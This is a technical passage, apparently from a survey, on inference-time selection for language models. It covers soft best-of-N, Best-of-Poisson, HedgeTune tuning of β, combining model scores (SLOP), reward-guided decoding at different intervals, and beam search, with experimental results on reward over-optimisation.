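3. Starting with both weights at 1, adjust them in small steps to raise the average true reward of the selected answers. A penalty on large weights is optional.
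4. Keep the final weights fixed for new problems.

The third step reuses the stored scores, so it needs no further generation. The penalty prevents the weights from growing without limit, which can happen when a sharper choice always looks better on the calibration problems. Changing τ changes the candidates, so weights fitted at one temperature may not suit another.

The same procedure works with more than two models. The combined score is a weighted sum of the models' scores, and the weights can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. Wang and colleagues call this a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP.

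Their first experiment used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with images. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text, chose among two to five options. The team paired it with an artificial reward whose accuracy they could set. They fitted the weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. Without the reward, the model was right 63.4% of the time when sampling and 66.1% when it always took its most likely option. Choosing by the reward alone gave the accuracy the team had set, so a poor reward made the results much worse.

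The calibrated combination of base model and reward generally did better than either alone. With a very accurate reward, the best α was close to 0, so the base model had almost no influence. With a moderately accurate reward, α was larger. When the reward's accuracy was below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing, the best β was negative, because a reward that is usually wrong helps to rule options out. Fixing α at 1 and not allowing β below 0 essentially reproduces HedgeTune, and under that restriction the most the method could do with such a reward was remove its influence by setting β to 0.

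This shows that calibration can limit the damage from a faulty reward. It does not test the particular danger of sampling at high temperature, because the answers were single letters. No option could get a wrongly high reward through strange wording, and every option was available at any temperature.

The second experiment used full written solutions to GSM8K problems. One of four small language models generated up to 200 candidates, and all four scored them, with no separate reward model. Each score was the average log-probability per token. Averaging avoids penalising long answers, but the weights no longer correspond exactly to powers of whole-answer probabilities. The team calibrated on 200 problems and tested on 1,119. The table gives average accuracy for pools of 20 to 200 candidates. The third column shows the best result from best-of-N using either one model's score or the plain sum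 of all four.

| Model that generated the answers | Single answer | Best form of best-of-N | SLOP, random selection | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Taking the highest calibrated score beat the best form of best-of-N by 1.4 to 3.4 points for the three weaker models, but was 0.2 points worse for the strongest. Calibration made a larger difference when compared with equal weights, which gave 55.5% for Gemma-3-1B and 56.0% for Qwen2-1.5B.

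Wang and colleagues report that Phi-3.5-mini, the most accurate of the four models, had the largest fitted weight whichever model generated the answers. When Gemma-3-1B generated them, the weight on Gemma's own score was almost zero. Much of the gain therefore came from a stronger model scoring weaker models' answers, rather than from a better temperature for the model that wrote them.

Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. In the paper's simplified model of yes-or-no questions, the judges are equally reliable and their scores follow normal distributions. If each judge is right 84% of the time, four judges with unrelated errors are together right 98% of the time. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, four judges reach only 90%, and no number of judges can exceed 92%.

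Neither experiment compared candidates drawn at different values of τ, so it is unclear whether calibrated weights would make high temperatures safe, or how many labelled problems this would take.

### Open-ended text

The experiments above all use mathematics, code or multiple-choice questions, where researchers can check each answer. They do not include essays, advice or ordinary conversation, and both *Tail Competition* and Wang and colleagues leave wider tasks to future work. These studies therefore give little direct evidence on how τ affects over-optimisation in open-ended text.

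Results for essays may differ from those for mathematics. In mathematics, an unusual final answer is often wrong, but an unusual essay may be better than a typical one, so a penalty on unlikely text could make the writing dull without making it more accurate. Majority and weighted voting do not apply directly, because two good essays seldom match. The effect is also harder to measure, because the judge is usually another model and may share the reward model's errors.

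A useful experiment would draw answers to the same prompts at several temperatures, select among them with one reward model at several values of N, and have people compare the selected answers. It would also need ratings of randomly chosen answers at each temperature, to help distinguish whether a drop in quality came from worse candidates, worse selection or both.

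## How strictly to follow the reward scores

The selection sharpness β does not affect which answers the base model writes, so a developer can try many values of β on one stored pool of scored answers. Each new value of τ requires a new pool. The two settings also deal with overrated answers differently. Lowering τ keeps unusual answers out of the pool, while lowering β leaves them in but gives their high scores less weight.

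### Four candidates, one of them overrated

Soft best-of-N returns each candidate with probability proportional to exp(β × score). Suppose that, in a pool of four candidates, the reward model scores A, B and C correctly but gives D a score that is far too high.

| Candidate | Proxy reward | True reward | Chance at β = 0 | Chance at β = 1 | Chance at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25% | 12% | 0.2% |
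| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 19% | 2% |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 31% | 26% |
| D | 1.2 | 0.1 | 25% | 38% | 71% |

These chances give the following averages.

| β | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 0.34 |
| Infinity (best-of-4) | 1.20 | 0.10 |

As β increases, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward peaks near β = 1.5 and then falls. This happens because raising β separates answers with large score gaps before those with small ones. D's odds against A are exp(1.2β), or 3.3 to 1 at β = 1, while its odds against C are only exp(0.2β), or 1.2 to 1. A mild β therefore makes the clearly worse answers much less likely without relying much on the doubtful ranking of the top two.

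Soft selection does worse than best-of-4 when the scores are right. At β = 1, it returns A 12% of the time, although the reward model correctly ranks A last. If D really were worth 1.2, soft selection would average 0.87, while best-of-4 would always get 1.20.

### How many candidates a given β needs

As N grows, soft best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution with the same β. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, proved that if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

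KL(tilted‖soft best-of-N) ≤ sinh²(β/2) / N

where sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. The bound grows quickly with β. To guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 nats, it requires 3 candidates at β = 1, about 370 at β = 5 and about 55,000 at β = 10. (The paper writes λ for 1/β.)

A high β requires many candidates because the tilted distribution then puts most of its probability on the answers with the highest rewards, which may be rare. If the best answer appears once in 1,000 draws, a pool of 50 candidates usually won't include it, whatever the value of β.

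With bounded rewards, the KL divergence is of order 1/N², so Verdun and colleagues are wrong in their further claim that the rate of 1/N cannot be improved. The probability of each answer differs from its tilted value by a fraction of order 1/N, and for small differences KL divergence depends on their squares. For two equally likely answers with rewards 0 and 1, and β = 1, the bound at N = 10 is 0.027 nats and the actual divergence is 0.0009. At N = 100 the bound is 0.0027 and the divergence is about 0.000008. The bound is safe to use, but it can greatly overstate the number of candidates needed.

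In another example from the paper, the tilted distribution has a higher average reward than best-of-N at the same KL divergence from the base model. Three answers have probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-5 has a divergence of 0.60 nats and an average reward of 0.28. It returns the middle answer 54% of the time because it uses only the ranking of the rewards, so the middle answer's small advantage over the worst one counts as much as a large one would. At the same divergence, the tilted distribution has a β of about 3.4. Its average reward is 0.37 because it gives the best answer a probability of 41%.

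Soft selection from five candidates cannot match this, because only 23% of five-candidate pools contain the best answer. With 50 candidates, 92% of pools contain it, and soft selection can come close to the tilted distribution. Achieving the better trade-off between reward and divergence therefore takes more computation than best-of-5.

### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N requires a choice of both N and β. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has a single setting, μ:

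1. Draw a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and add 1 so that there is always at least one candidate.
2. Draw that many answers from the base model.
3. Return the one with the highest proxy reward.

The average number of candidates is μ + 1. If u is an answer's proxy rank, from 0 to 1, the returned answer's rank has density

(1 + μu) × exp(μ(u − 1))

A tilted distribution that uses ranks as rewards has a density proportional to exp(βu), where u is the rank. Best-of-Poisson has a similar shape because its density is an exponential multiplied by 1 + μu, which changes much more slowly than the exponential when μ is large. Khalaf and colleagues find that when both distributions give the same average rank, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model exceeds the tilted distribution's by at most 0.007 nats.

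This is a small improvement on ordinary best-of-N, for which the same calculation gives a gap of at most about 0.023 nats, at N = 3. Best-of-Poisson's more useful feature is that μ can take any positive value. At μ = 0.5, for example, it averages 1.5 candidates, so a developer can choose a strength between best-of-1 and best-of-2. But like best-of-N, it uses only the order of the scores and not the size of the gaps between them, so it would not help in the example with rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820.

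### Finding the right β with HedgeTune

HedgeTune can tune best-of-N, soft best-of-N or Best-of-Poisson. For soft best-of-N, it works as follows:

1. Generate a sample of answers and record each one's proxy reward and true reward. The true rewards can come from a stronger reward model or a language model acting as judge, which would be too expensive to run on every answer in normal use.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its rank, scaled from 0 to 1.
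3. Fix N and form many random pools of N answers.
4. For a trial value of β, calculate the selection probabilities in each pool and the covariance between true reward and rank under those probabilities.
5. Average the covariances over the pools and adjust β until the average is zero.

The covariance matters because it equals the slope of the true reward as β changes. In a pool where candidate i has rank uᵢ, true reward qᵢ and selection probability pᵢ, a small increase in β changes pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where ū is the average rank under the selection probabilities. Candidates ranked above ū gain probability and those below lose it. The average true reward therefore changes at the rate

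Σᵢ pᵢ (uᵢ − ū) qᵢ

which is the covariance of rank and true reward. If it is positive, the better candidates still tend to be the higher-ranked ones, and raising β helps. If it is negative, raising β does harm.

The same formula holds with scores in place of ranks. For the four candidates above, the covariance is 0.07 at β = 0, 0.02 at β = 1 and −0.04 at β = 5. It crosses zero near the β that gives the highest true reward.

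The covariance has to be calculated within each pool and then averaged across pools. A single covariance over the answers selected from all the pools would also include differences between pools, which β cannot affect. The main theorem in Khalaf and colleagues' paper leaves out this condition, but the proof in the paper's appendix includes it.

Using ranks instead of raw scores stops the effect of β from depending on the scale of the scores. At β = 5, the top-ranked answer is always about 148 times as likely to be chosen as the bottom-ranked one, whichever reward model supplied the scores. But ranks discard the sizes of the gaps between scores, which are useful if the reward model is more reliable when one answer leads by a wide margin.

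A zero covariance can mark a minimum or a lower peak as well as the best β. The paper's claim of a single turning point does not cover soft best-of-N, and the paper reports that simple versions of the calculation were numerically unstable for this method. A developer can check the result by calculating the average true reward at a range of β values, which requires no further generation or scoring. If the covariance is negative at every β, the best choice is β = 0, which ignores the reward model. If it is positive at every β, the best choice is ordinary best-of-N.

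### Experiments with tuned selection

Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on a proxy reward with an artificial fault. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post at τ = 1, and treated an existing reward model's scores as the true rewards. The proxy matched these scores except among the top summaries, where they made better summaries score lower. They varied the share of summaries affected from 5% to 20%.

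As N grew, best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson kept raising the proxy reward, while the true reward rose and then fell. With 5% of the scores wrong, from around N = 50, soft best-of-N at its best β gave a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-N. The "true reward" in this comparison is the probability that the selected summary scores at least 10% higher than a random one, not the average quality.

Several features of the test favour soft selection. It used only one prompt, and the team chose β with access to the true rewards. The comparison also held N equal, although a developer worried about over-optimisation could draw fewer candidates. In the earlier example where the top-ranked 5% of answers are worthless, soft selection from a very large pool, using ranks as scores, reaches an average quality of at most 0.59, at β of about 4.5. Best-of-50 reaches only 0.07, but best-of-4 reaches 0.62.

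The second experiment used proxy reward models whose errors arose in training. The base model was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm instructions, and a reward model trained on human preferences provided the true rewards. The team trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by this larger reward model. In half of the training sets, they flipped 25% of the labels at random. They trained each proxy with four random seeds and used it to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

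When over-optimisation occurred, best-of-N with the right N and Best-of-Poisson with the right μ reached the peak true reward. Soft best-of-N with a suitable β reached the same peak, and its true reward did not fall as N grew further. When selecting by the proxy reward lowered the true reward at every strength, the best β was 0. These results support tuning the strength of selection, but they do not show that tuning β is better than tuning N.

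Tuning β is most useful when a large pool already exists or when some prompts need many candidates. But one β may not suit every kind of error. In Khattar and colleagues' robot-control experiments, the best value depended on the type of fault in the verifier. Wang and colleagues fitted β together with α, the weight on the base model's own probabilities, because how much to trust the reward also depends on how good the base model is.

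### A model with an optimal selection temperature

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study a model simple enough to solve with algebra. They call 1/β the temperature of the rewarding process. The assumptions are as follows:

- An answer is a single number, and the correct answer is a linear function of the input.
- A linear model, trained by Bayesian regression on noisy examples, supplies the candidates. For each input, they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s.
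- The judge has its own linear function, which gives a target for each input. A candidate's reward is minus its squared distance from this target.
- Soft best-of-N selects one candidate, and its error is its squared distance from the correct answer.

The judge's errors come from having the wrong target. A simple case shows how they affect the best β. Suppose the candidates are centred on the correct answer, the judge's target is a distance e away from it, and the pool is very large. The selected answers then follow a normal distribution whose centre has moved a fraction a of the way to the judge's target, where

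a = 2βs² / (1 + 2βs²)

Their variance is s²(1 − a), so the average error is

a²e² + s²(1 − a)

The first part is the error copied from the judge, and the second is the remaining scatter among the selected answers. Raising β increases the first and reduces the second. If e² is greater than s²/2, the total is lowest at

1/β = 4e² − 2s²

Otherwise, the scatter is a bigger problem than the judge's mistake, and the best β is infinite. The table gives results for s = 1, where an unselected candidate has an average error of 1.

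| Judge's mistake (e) | Best 1/β | Error at the best β | Error at very high β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.94 | 4 |

The optimal temperature therefore rises with the judge's error. A judge with e = 2 still helps slightly at a very high temperature, but following it strictly makes the resulting error four times as large as using no judge.

For pools of more than two candidates, Halder and Pehlevan expand the error in powers of β and keep the first two correction terms. In the same special case, their formula for the optimum becomes

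1/β ≈ 4(1 − 2/N)(s² + e²)

The formula's temperature also rises with the judge's error, and the factor 1 − 2/N makes selection gentler for larger pools. The formula is reliable only when 1/β is well above s². For e = 2 and a very large pool, it gives 20 instead of the exact 14. For a perfect judge, it still gives a positive temperature, although the best choice is then to take the top score every time. The paper's analysis confirms this, since with a perfect judge and strict selection the error falls in proportion to 1/N². The optimal β is therefore finite only when the judge's error is large enough.

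The candidates may also be centred on the wrong value. If the judge's target and the correct answer lie on opposite sides of that centre, selection can pull answers further from the truth. Once this effect outweighs the benefit of reducing scatter, the best β is 0.

An inaccurate judge can also give better results than an accurate one. Selected answers move only part of the way to the judge's target, so a target somewhat beyond the correct answer can bring them closer to the correct answer. Bayesian regression tends to give predictions that are too close to zero, so a judge whose target is too far from zero can correct for this.

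Halder and Pehlevan looked for the same pattern on GSM8K, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct writing solutions and Mistral-7B-Instruct scoring them. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate temperature. When they gave the judge a more detailed prompt to make it stronger, the best temperature fell, as the theoretical model predicts. But the new prompt may also have changed the spread of the scores. If it halved every gap between scores, the best temperature (1/β) would halve too, even if the judge were no more accurate. Comparing ranks or standardised scores would help separate the two explanations.

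The model also includes only one kind of error. For each input, the judge's target is wrong by a fixed amount, and a candidate far from that target always gets a low score. The model leaves out rare answers whose scores are far too high. Its formula is therefore useful for understanding how the best β changes, but not for calculating β for a language model.

### Guidance strength in image generation

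Diffusion models create an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, a reward model can supply a gradient, which shows how to change the image to raise its score. Guidance adds this gradient multiplied by a number called the guidance strength. This number plays the same role as β, and the aim is again to sample from a tilted distribution. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, raise the strength gradually from zero, because predictions of the finished image are unreliable while it is still mostly noise. They also develop several images in parallel and keep the most promising. When they optimised an aesthetic score at full strength throughout, scores from ImageReward, a separate model of human preferences, were low even with 32 parallel images. With a gradual increase, 4 or 8 images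 were enough for high scores on both measures.

High strength causes problems partly because common guidance methods overshoot the distribution they aim for. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, prove this for normal distributions with a simple quadratic reward. In one dimension, with β equal to 1 divided by the original variance, exact tilting leaves a third of the variance, but guidance based on a single predicted outcome leaves only 14%. Weakening guidance mainly in the early steps corrects this, but a lower constant strength does not. Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, instead restrict the direction of each change. They repeatedly adjust the noise that a one-step model turns into an image, so as to raise the reward. Before each adjustment, they alter the gradient to give it the statistical properties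 of random noise, which removes the need to tune a penalty weight. After 200 adjustments, the aesthetic score had risen from 5.99 to 8.91, compared with 7.13 for the best penalty-based method, while PickScore, a separate measure, barely changed, from 0.219 to 0.220. PickScore is also a learned reward model, so it may share errors with the aesthetic score.

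## How often to consult the reward during generation

Best-of-N consults the reward model once, after the base model has finished every candidate. Other methods consult it during generation to decide which unfinished answers to continue. Consulting it more often usually achieves a given reward with less generated text, because the base model stops adding to answers that start badly. But it also gives the reward model's errors more chances to affect the result, and a reward model trained on finished answers may score unfinished ones inaccurately.

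### Tokens, blocks, sentences and whole answers

ARGS, the method of Khanov and colleagues, consults the reward model at every token. It scores the text so far with each of the N most likely next tokens added, and its greedy version picks the token with the highest value of

z(i) + w × r(text so far + token i)

where z(i) is the base model's score for token i and w is the reward weight. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, draw the token at random instead, with probability proportional to exp(z(i) + β r(i)), where r(i) is the reward after adding token i and lies between 0 and 1. Suppose three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0 and rewards 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. With β = 2, the first token's probability falls from 67% to 37%, the second's rises from 24% to 54%, and the third's stays at 9%.

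The base model scores every possible next token in one step, so these methods generate no unused text, but they need N reward scores for every token. Deng and Raffel reduce this computation with a small reward model that stores its earlier computations and processes only the new token. They train it to score every prefix of a text as well as the whole text. With GPT-2 Small as the reward model, guided generation took 3.4 times as much computation as unguided generation for GPT-2 Large, but only 3% more for a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

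On prompts that often lead to toxic text, the method gave the lowest toxicity of all those compared, including some that retrained the base model. A separate classifier measured the toxicity, so the result does not depend only on the guiding reward. Raising β reduced toxicity further but made the text less fluent.

Khanov and colleagues found that average reward rose with the reward weight w up to a point and then fell, even though they measured it with the same reward model that guided the text. Since the proxy reward itself fell, the decline was not over-optimisation. They suggest that a high weight favours tokens with an immediate reward, which makes the rest of the answer worse.

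*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar token rule with a different score. Its prefix scorer predicts the average reward of the finished answers that the base model would write from the current point. The paper also applies the scorer to blocks of tokens. The base model writes N continuations of M tokens each, the system keeps the highest-scoring one, and the process repeats. The first text is ready after M tokens, whereas best-of-N shows nothing until all its candidates are complete.

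For a final answer of T tokens, the costs are as follows.

| Guidance interval | Selection rule | Tokens generated | Reward scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Adjust the scores of N likely tokens | T | N × T |
| Block of M tokens | Keep the best of N blocks | N × T | N × T/M |
| Sentence | Keep the best of N sentences | about N × T | N × number of sentences |
| Whole answer | Keep the best of N answers | about N × T | N |

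Mudgal and colleagues compared these intervals using a reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, with a larger language model as the judge. Blockwise selection gave much higher win rates than token-level guidance at the same KL divergence, but neither matched best-of-N. This may be because the prefix scorers were less accurate than the original reward model, ranking about 63% of pairs of finished answers correctly compared with 71%.

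### Choosing image captions sentence by sentence

Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, used sentence-level selection to reduce hallucination in image captions, meaning the mention of objects that are not in the image. Their method works as follows:

1. Given the image and the caption so far, the base model writes N possible next sentences.
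2. Two reward models score the caption with each sentence added.
3. The system keeps the sentence with the highest value of w × precision reward + (1 − w) × recall reward.
4. The process repeats until the base model ends the caption.

Scoring only at full stops avoids penalising a caption because it breaks off in the middle of a word or phrase.

The precision reward comes from a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model trained on about 30,600 comparisons in which the preferred answer had no hallucinations. The model ranked 82% of held-out pairs correctly, but only 68% of pairs from a dataset it had not seen in training. The recall reward uses an object detector to list the objects in the image, counts the objects in the caption that match the list, and divides by the length of the list. It does not penalise captions for mentioning absent objects.

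The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 images from the COCO dataset, with 30 candidates per sentence.

| Method | Mentioned objects that are absent | Captions with an absent object | Objects in the image that the caption mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no reward | 15.05% | 48.94% | 81.30% |
| Precision reward only (w = 1) | 4.53% | 18.19% | 76.04% |
| w = 0.5 | 5.34% | 22.54% | 78.63% |
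| w = 0.25 | 7.67% | 32.63% | 81.56% |
| Recall reward only (w = 0) | 24.20% | 73.42% | 85.23% |

The precision reward cut hallucination by 70%, but it also lowered recall by about 5 percentage points. The recall reward alone raised recall by 4 points, but hallucination rose to 24.2% because that reward does not measure false objects. Combining the two rewards with w = 0.25 cut hallucination to about half the greedy level without lowering recall. A combination of two incomplete rewards can therefore work better than either one alone.

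Selecting by sentence also required generating far less text. With the precision reward, five candidates per sentence gave less hallucination than choosing the best of 30 complete captions, so the method was more than six times as sample-efficient. It needed more reward scores for each candidate caption, but these added little computation because the reward models were much smaller than the base model. A caption took 1.35 seconds with greedy decoding, 6.8 seconds with 10 candidates per sentence and 14.8 seconds with 30.

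These results give little information about sampling temperature. Mañas and colleagues used τ = 1.0 for LLaVA-1.5 and τ = 0.2 for two newer models, Llama-3.2-Vision and SmolVLM-2. They chose these values for performance but did not publish a temperature sweep. Some of the extra hallucination under the recall reward may come from sampling at τ = 1.0, because the baseline is greedy decoding rather than unselected samples at the same τ. The newer models improved less, with hallucination under the precision reward falling from 5.8% to 4.4% and from 6.1% to 4.3%. This could be because they started with fewer errors or because their candidates were probably more alike at τ = 0.2, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

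The choice of reward model mattered too. The supplement to *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* reports a test that replaced the trained precision reward with SigLIP, a general model for matching images with text. With SigLIP, hallucination rose from 4.5% to 7.2% and recall fell. More training data did not always help, as adding a dataset of 83,000 comparisons raised hallucination at w = 0.5 from 5.3% to 7.8%.

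### Why efficiency and risk rise together

Choosing among five candidates at each of five sentences generates about as much text as best-of-5 but applies much stronger selection. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences of its parts, each conditioned on the preceding text. A choice among five adds at most log 5 − 4/5, or 0.81 nats, so five choices add at most 4.05 nats. Best-of-N reaches the same bound at about N = 155.

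The table extends this to other intervals for a 100-token answer, with five candidates at each choice. The total generated is about 500 tokens in every row.

| Guidance interval | Choices | Reward scores | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Best-of-N with the same bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 | 5 | 0.81 | 5 |
| Sentence of 20 tokens | 5 | 25 | 4.05 | 155 |
| Block of 10 tokens | 10 | 50 | 8.09 | 8,900 |
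| Block of 5 tokens | 20 | 100 | 16.19 | 29 million |

These are upper bounds, and they are much too high for short blocks, where the base model may write the same five tokens several times.

The extra reward and the extra risk both come from stronger selection, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose an answer's proxy reward is the sum of its five sentences' rewards, which are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Choosing the best of five whole answers raises the total by 2.60 on average. Choosing the best of five at each sentence raises it by 5.81, a gain that would otherwise require choosing from about 130 whole answers. If half the variance of each score is error, choosing at each sentence increases both the winner's average error and its average gain in quality from 1.30 to 2.91. The answer therefore still improves if the errors are independent and normal, but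 if they are concentrated among the highest scores, the extra selection can push quality past its peak with far fewer candidates.

Soft selection has the same property, so a value of β that changes the distribution only slightly when applied once to a whole answer can change it a lot when applied at every token. As β increases, the tilted distribution's KL divergence grows at a rate of β times the reward's variance. A reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so each application adds at most β²/8 nats. At β = 1, this limit is 0.125 nats for one application and 12.5 nats for 100 tokens.

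An experiment by Mudgal and colleagues fits this account. They rewarded the base model for writing longer replies, a goal they could measure exactly. Blockwise selection with 6 candidates used less computation than best-of-50 and produced replies of about the same length, with about the same KL divergence from the base model. The bound on KL divergence is 2.88 nats for three choices among 6 and 2.93 nats for best-of-50.

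Mudgal and colleagues varied the block size, up to 32 tokens, using a reward for helpfulness and harmlessness. Smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate at the same KL divergence. Part of this difference may come from how they measured the divergence, because they used an upper bound instead of the actual value, and the bound overstates the divergence more for short blocks.

A high KL bound does not necessarily mean that quality has fallen. For a five-sentence caption, 30 candidates per sentence give a bound of 12.2 nats, the same as best-of-N with about half a million candidates. Mudgal and colleagues avoided KL values above 10 because they expected significant overfitting there, but Mañas and colleagues found less hallucination with 30 candidates than with 10. How far selection can safely go depends on the reward model's errors, which the KL bound does not measure.

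### Beam search at small and large budgets

The methods above keep only one unfinished answer at a time, so a bad early choice is permanent. Beam search keeps several. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, tested it on competition mathematics with Google's PaLM 2-S*. They used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and estimates how likely the base model is to reach a correct answer from there. With a budget of N, the search works as follows:

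1. Sample N possible first steps and score them.
2. Keep the N/M steps with the highest scores.
3. Sample M continuations of each, which gives N candidates again.
4. Repeat the scoring and selection until the solutions are complete, then choose the final answer by a vote weighted by score.

Beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind at the larger budgets, up to 256. On easy problems, beam search became less accurate as the budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-N did not. On fairly hard problems, beam search stayed ahead, and on the hardest ones no method made much progress.

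Snell and colleagues attribute the losses to exploitation of the reward model. Some of the solutions that search found ended in repeated steps with little content, and others had only one or two steps. On easy problems the base model already produces many correct solutions, so stronger selection can add little and can amplify the reward model's errors. On harder problems, the early scores help the base model reach solutions that it would rarely write unaided. The team also tried looking several steps ahead before scoring each step. This did worse than the other methods with the same amount of compute, even though it should make the scores more accurate.

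They then chose the search method according to each problem's estimated difficulty. In some cases this nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the samples, such as 16 instead of 64. The comparison excludes the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty. A follow-up, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), argues that the choice must also depend on the reward model, because in search methods the reward affects how solutions are generated as well as which one is selected. In practice, developers often use a process reward model trained on a different language model's solutions.

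Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, compared a trained process reward model with perplexity as scorers in the same search. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under the base model, and candidates with lower perplexity scored higher. The search kept k unfinished solutions and generated k continuations of each, so k = 4 meant 16 candidates at every step. The test had 5,975 questions in ten subjects.

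| Base model | Perplexity, k = 1 | Perplexity, k = 4 | Process reward, k = 1 | Process reward, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Wider search helped all three models when the trained scorer guided it, but none when perplexity did. The two declines under perplexity are uncertain because each is less than twice its standard error. With the trained scorer, results had not declined by k = 4, the largest width tested, so the experiment did not find the width at which search with that scorer starts to do harm.

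Dalal and colleagues propose a formula for the largest useful number of candidates:

1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²))

Here Δ is the one correct candidate's quality advantage, and σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors. The formula gives about 3 candidates when Δ equals σ, 8 when it is twice σ and 91 when it is three times σ. At roughly these numbers, the top-scoring wrong candidate starts to outscore the correct one on average.

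But the model behind the formula does not show that searching beyond this point is worse than not searching. With one correct candidate among n, the top-scoring candidate is always more likely to be correct than a random pick, which is right 1/n of the time. Accuracy falls in the model only because every added candidate is wrong. If correct candidates made up a fixed share of the pool, accuracy would rise with n, because scoring errors have the same spread for correct and wrong candidates. An actual decline would require another fault, such as more variable scores for wrong candidates or a scorer that tends to rate them higher. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a better scorer supports wider search than for setting a limit on width.

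A search can also build answers token by token and consult the reward only at the end. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that keeps the unfinished answers to which the base model assigns the highest probability and uses the reward model only to choose among the finished ones. If each correct token has a probability of 0.9, a complete correct answer of 100 tokens appears about once in 38,000 draws, but a step-by-step search can find each token easily. The paper's bound on the amount of search needed grows polynomially with the length of the answer, whereas comparable bounds for best-of-N can grow exponentially.

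The result depends on the strong assumption that every beginning of the correct answer is more likely than any other text of the same length, by a margin that grows with length. The correct token is then always the most likely next token, so greedy decoding would already find the answer. The theorem therefore has little bearing on problems where the base model favours a wrong step. He and colleagues also prove that, without the assumption, a search that keeps only one unfinished answer can lose the correct one at least three times in four, however many samples it draws.

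### Consulting the reward only at uncertain points

Fixed intervals spend as much effort on predictable text as on important choices. Some newer methods instead use the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, use high entropy as a sign that one unit of meaning has ended and another is about to begin. Their method, CARDS, works as follows:

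1. Generate text until the entropy of the next token reaches a threshold, or until the segment reaches a length limit such as 32 tokens.
2. Score the answer so far, including the new segment.
3. Accept the segment with probability min(1, exp(β × (score − target))). Otherwise, discard it and generate another.
4. Repeat until the answer is complete, raising the target as the text grows longer.

The team used a β of about 1.4. At that setting, a segment that reaches the target always passes, one that falls 1 point short passes 24% of the time, and one 2 points short passes 6%.

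Unlike best-of-N, this rule gives a segment no advantage for scoring far above the target rather than just reaching it. For a fixed target, accepted segments follow a tilted distribution in which every score above the target counts as equal to the target. This limits the effect of extreme errors within a segment, but an overrated segment still passes, and the target is a score from the same reward model.

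Li, Wang and colleagues counted the computation needed for answers of up to 128 tokens, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and a reward model of about the same size.

| Method | Base-model steps per answer | Reward scores per answer | Minutes per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 235 |
| Every token, 40 candidates | 128 | 5,120 | 239 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 76 |

CARDS took about a third of the time of either alternative. The token-level figure does not apply to Deng and Raffel's approach with a very small reward model, which would need much less computation. CARDS also loses part of its advantage when it processes several prompts together, because uncertain points occur at different places in each answer. In a test with Mistral-7B, the team made all answers in a batch end their segments at the same time. Increasing the batch from one prompt to four raised the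 number of base-model steps from 568 to 927 and lowered the average reward from 12.2 to 9.7.

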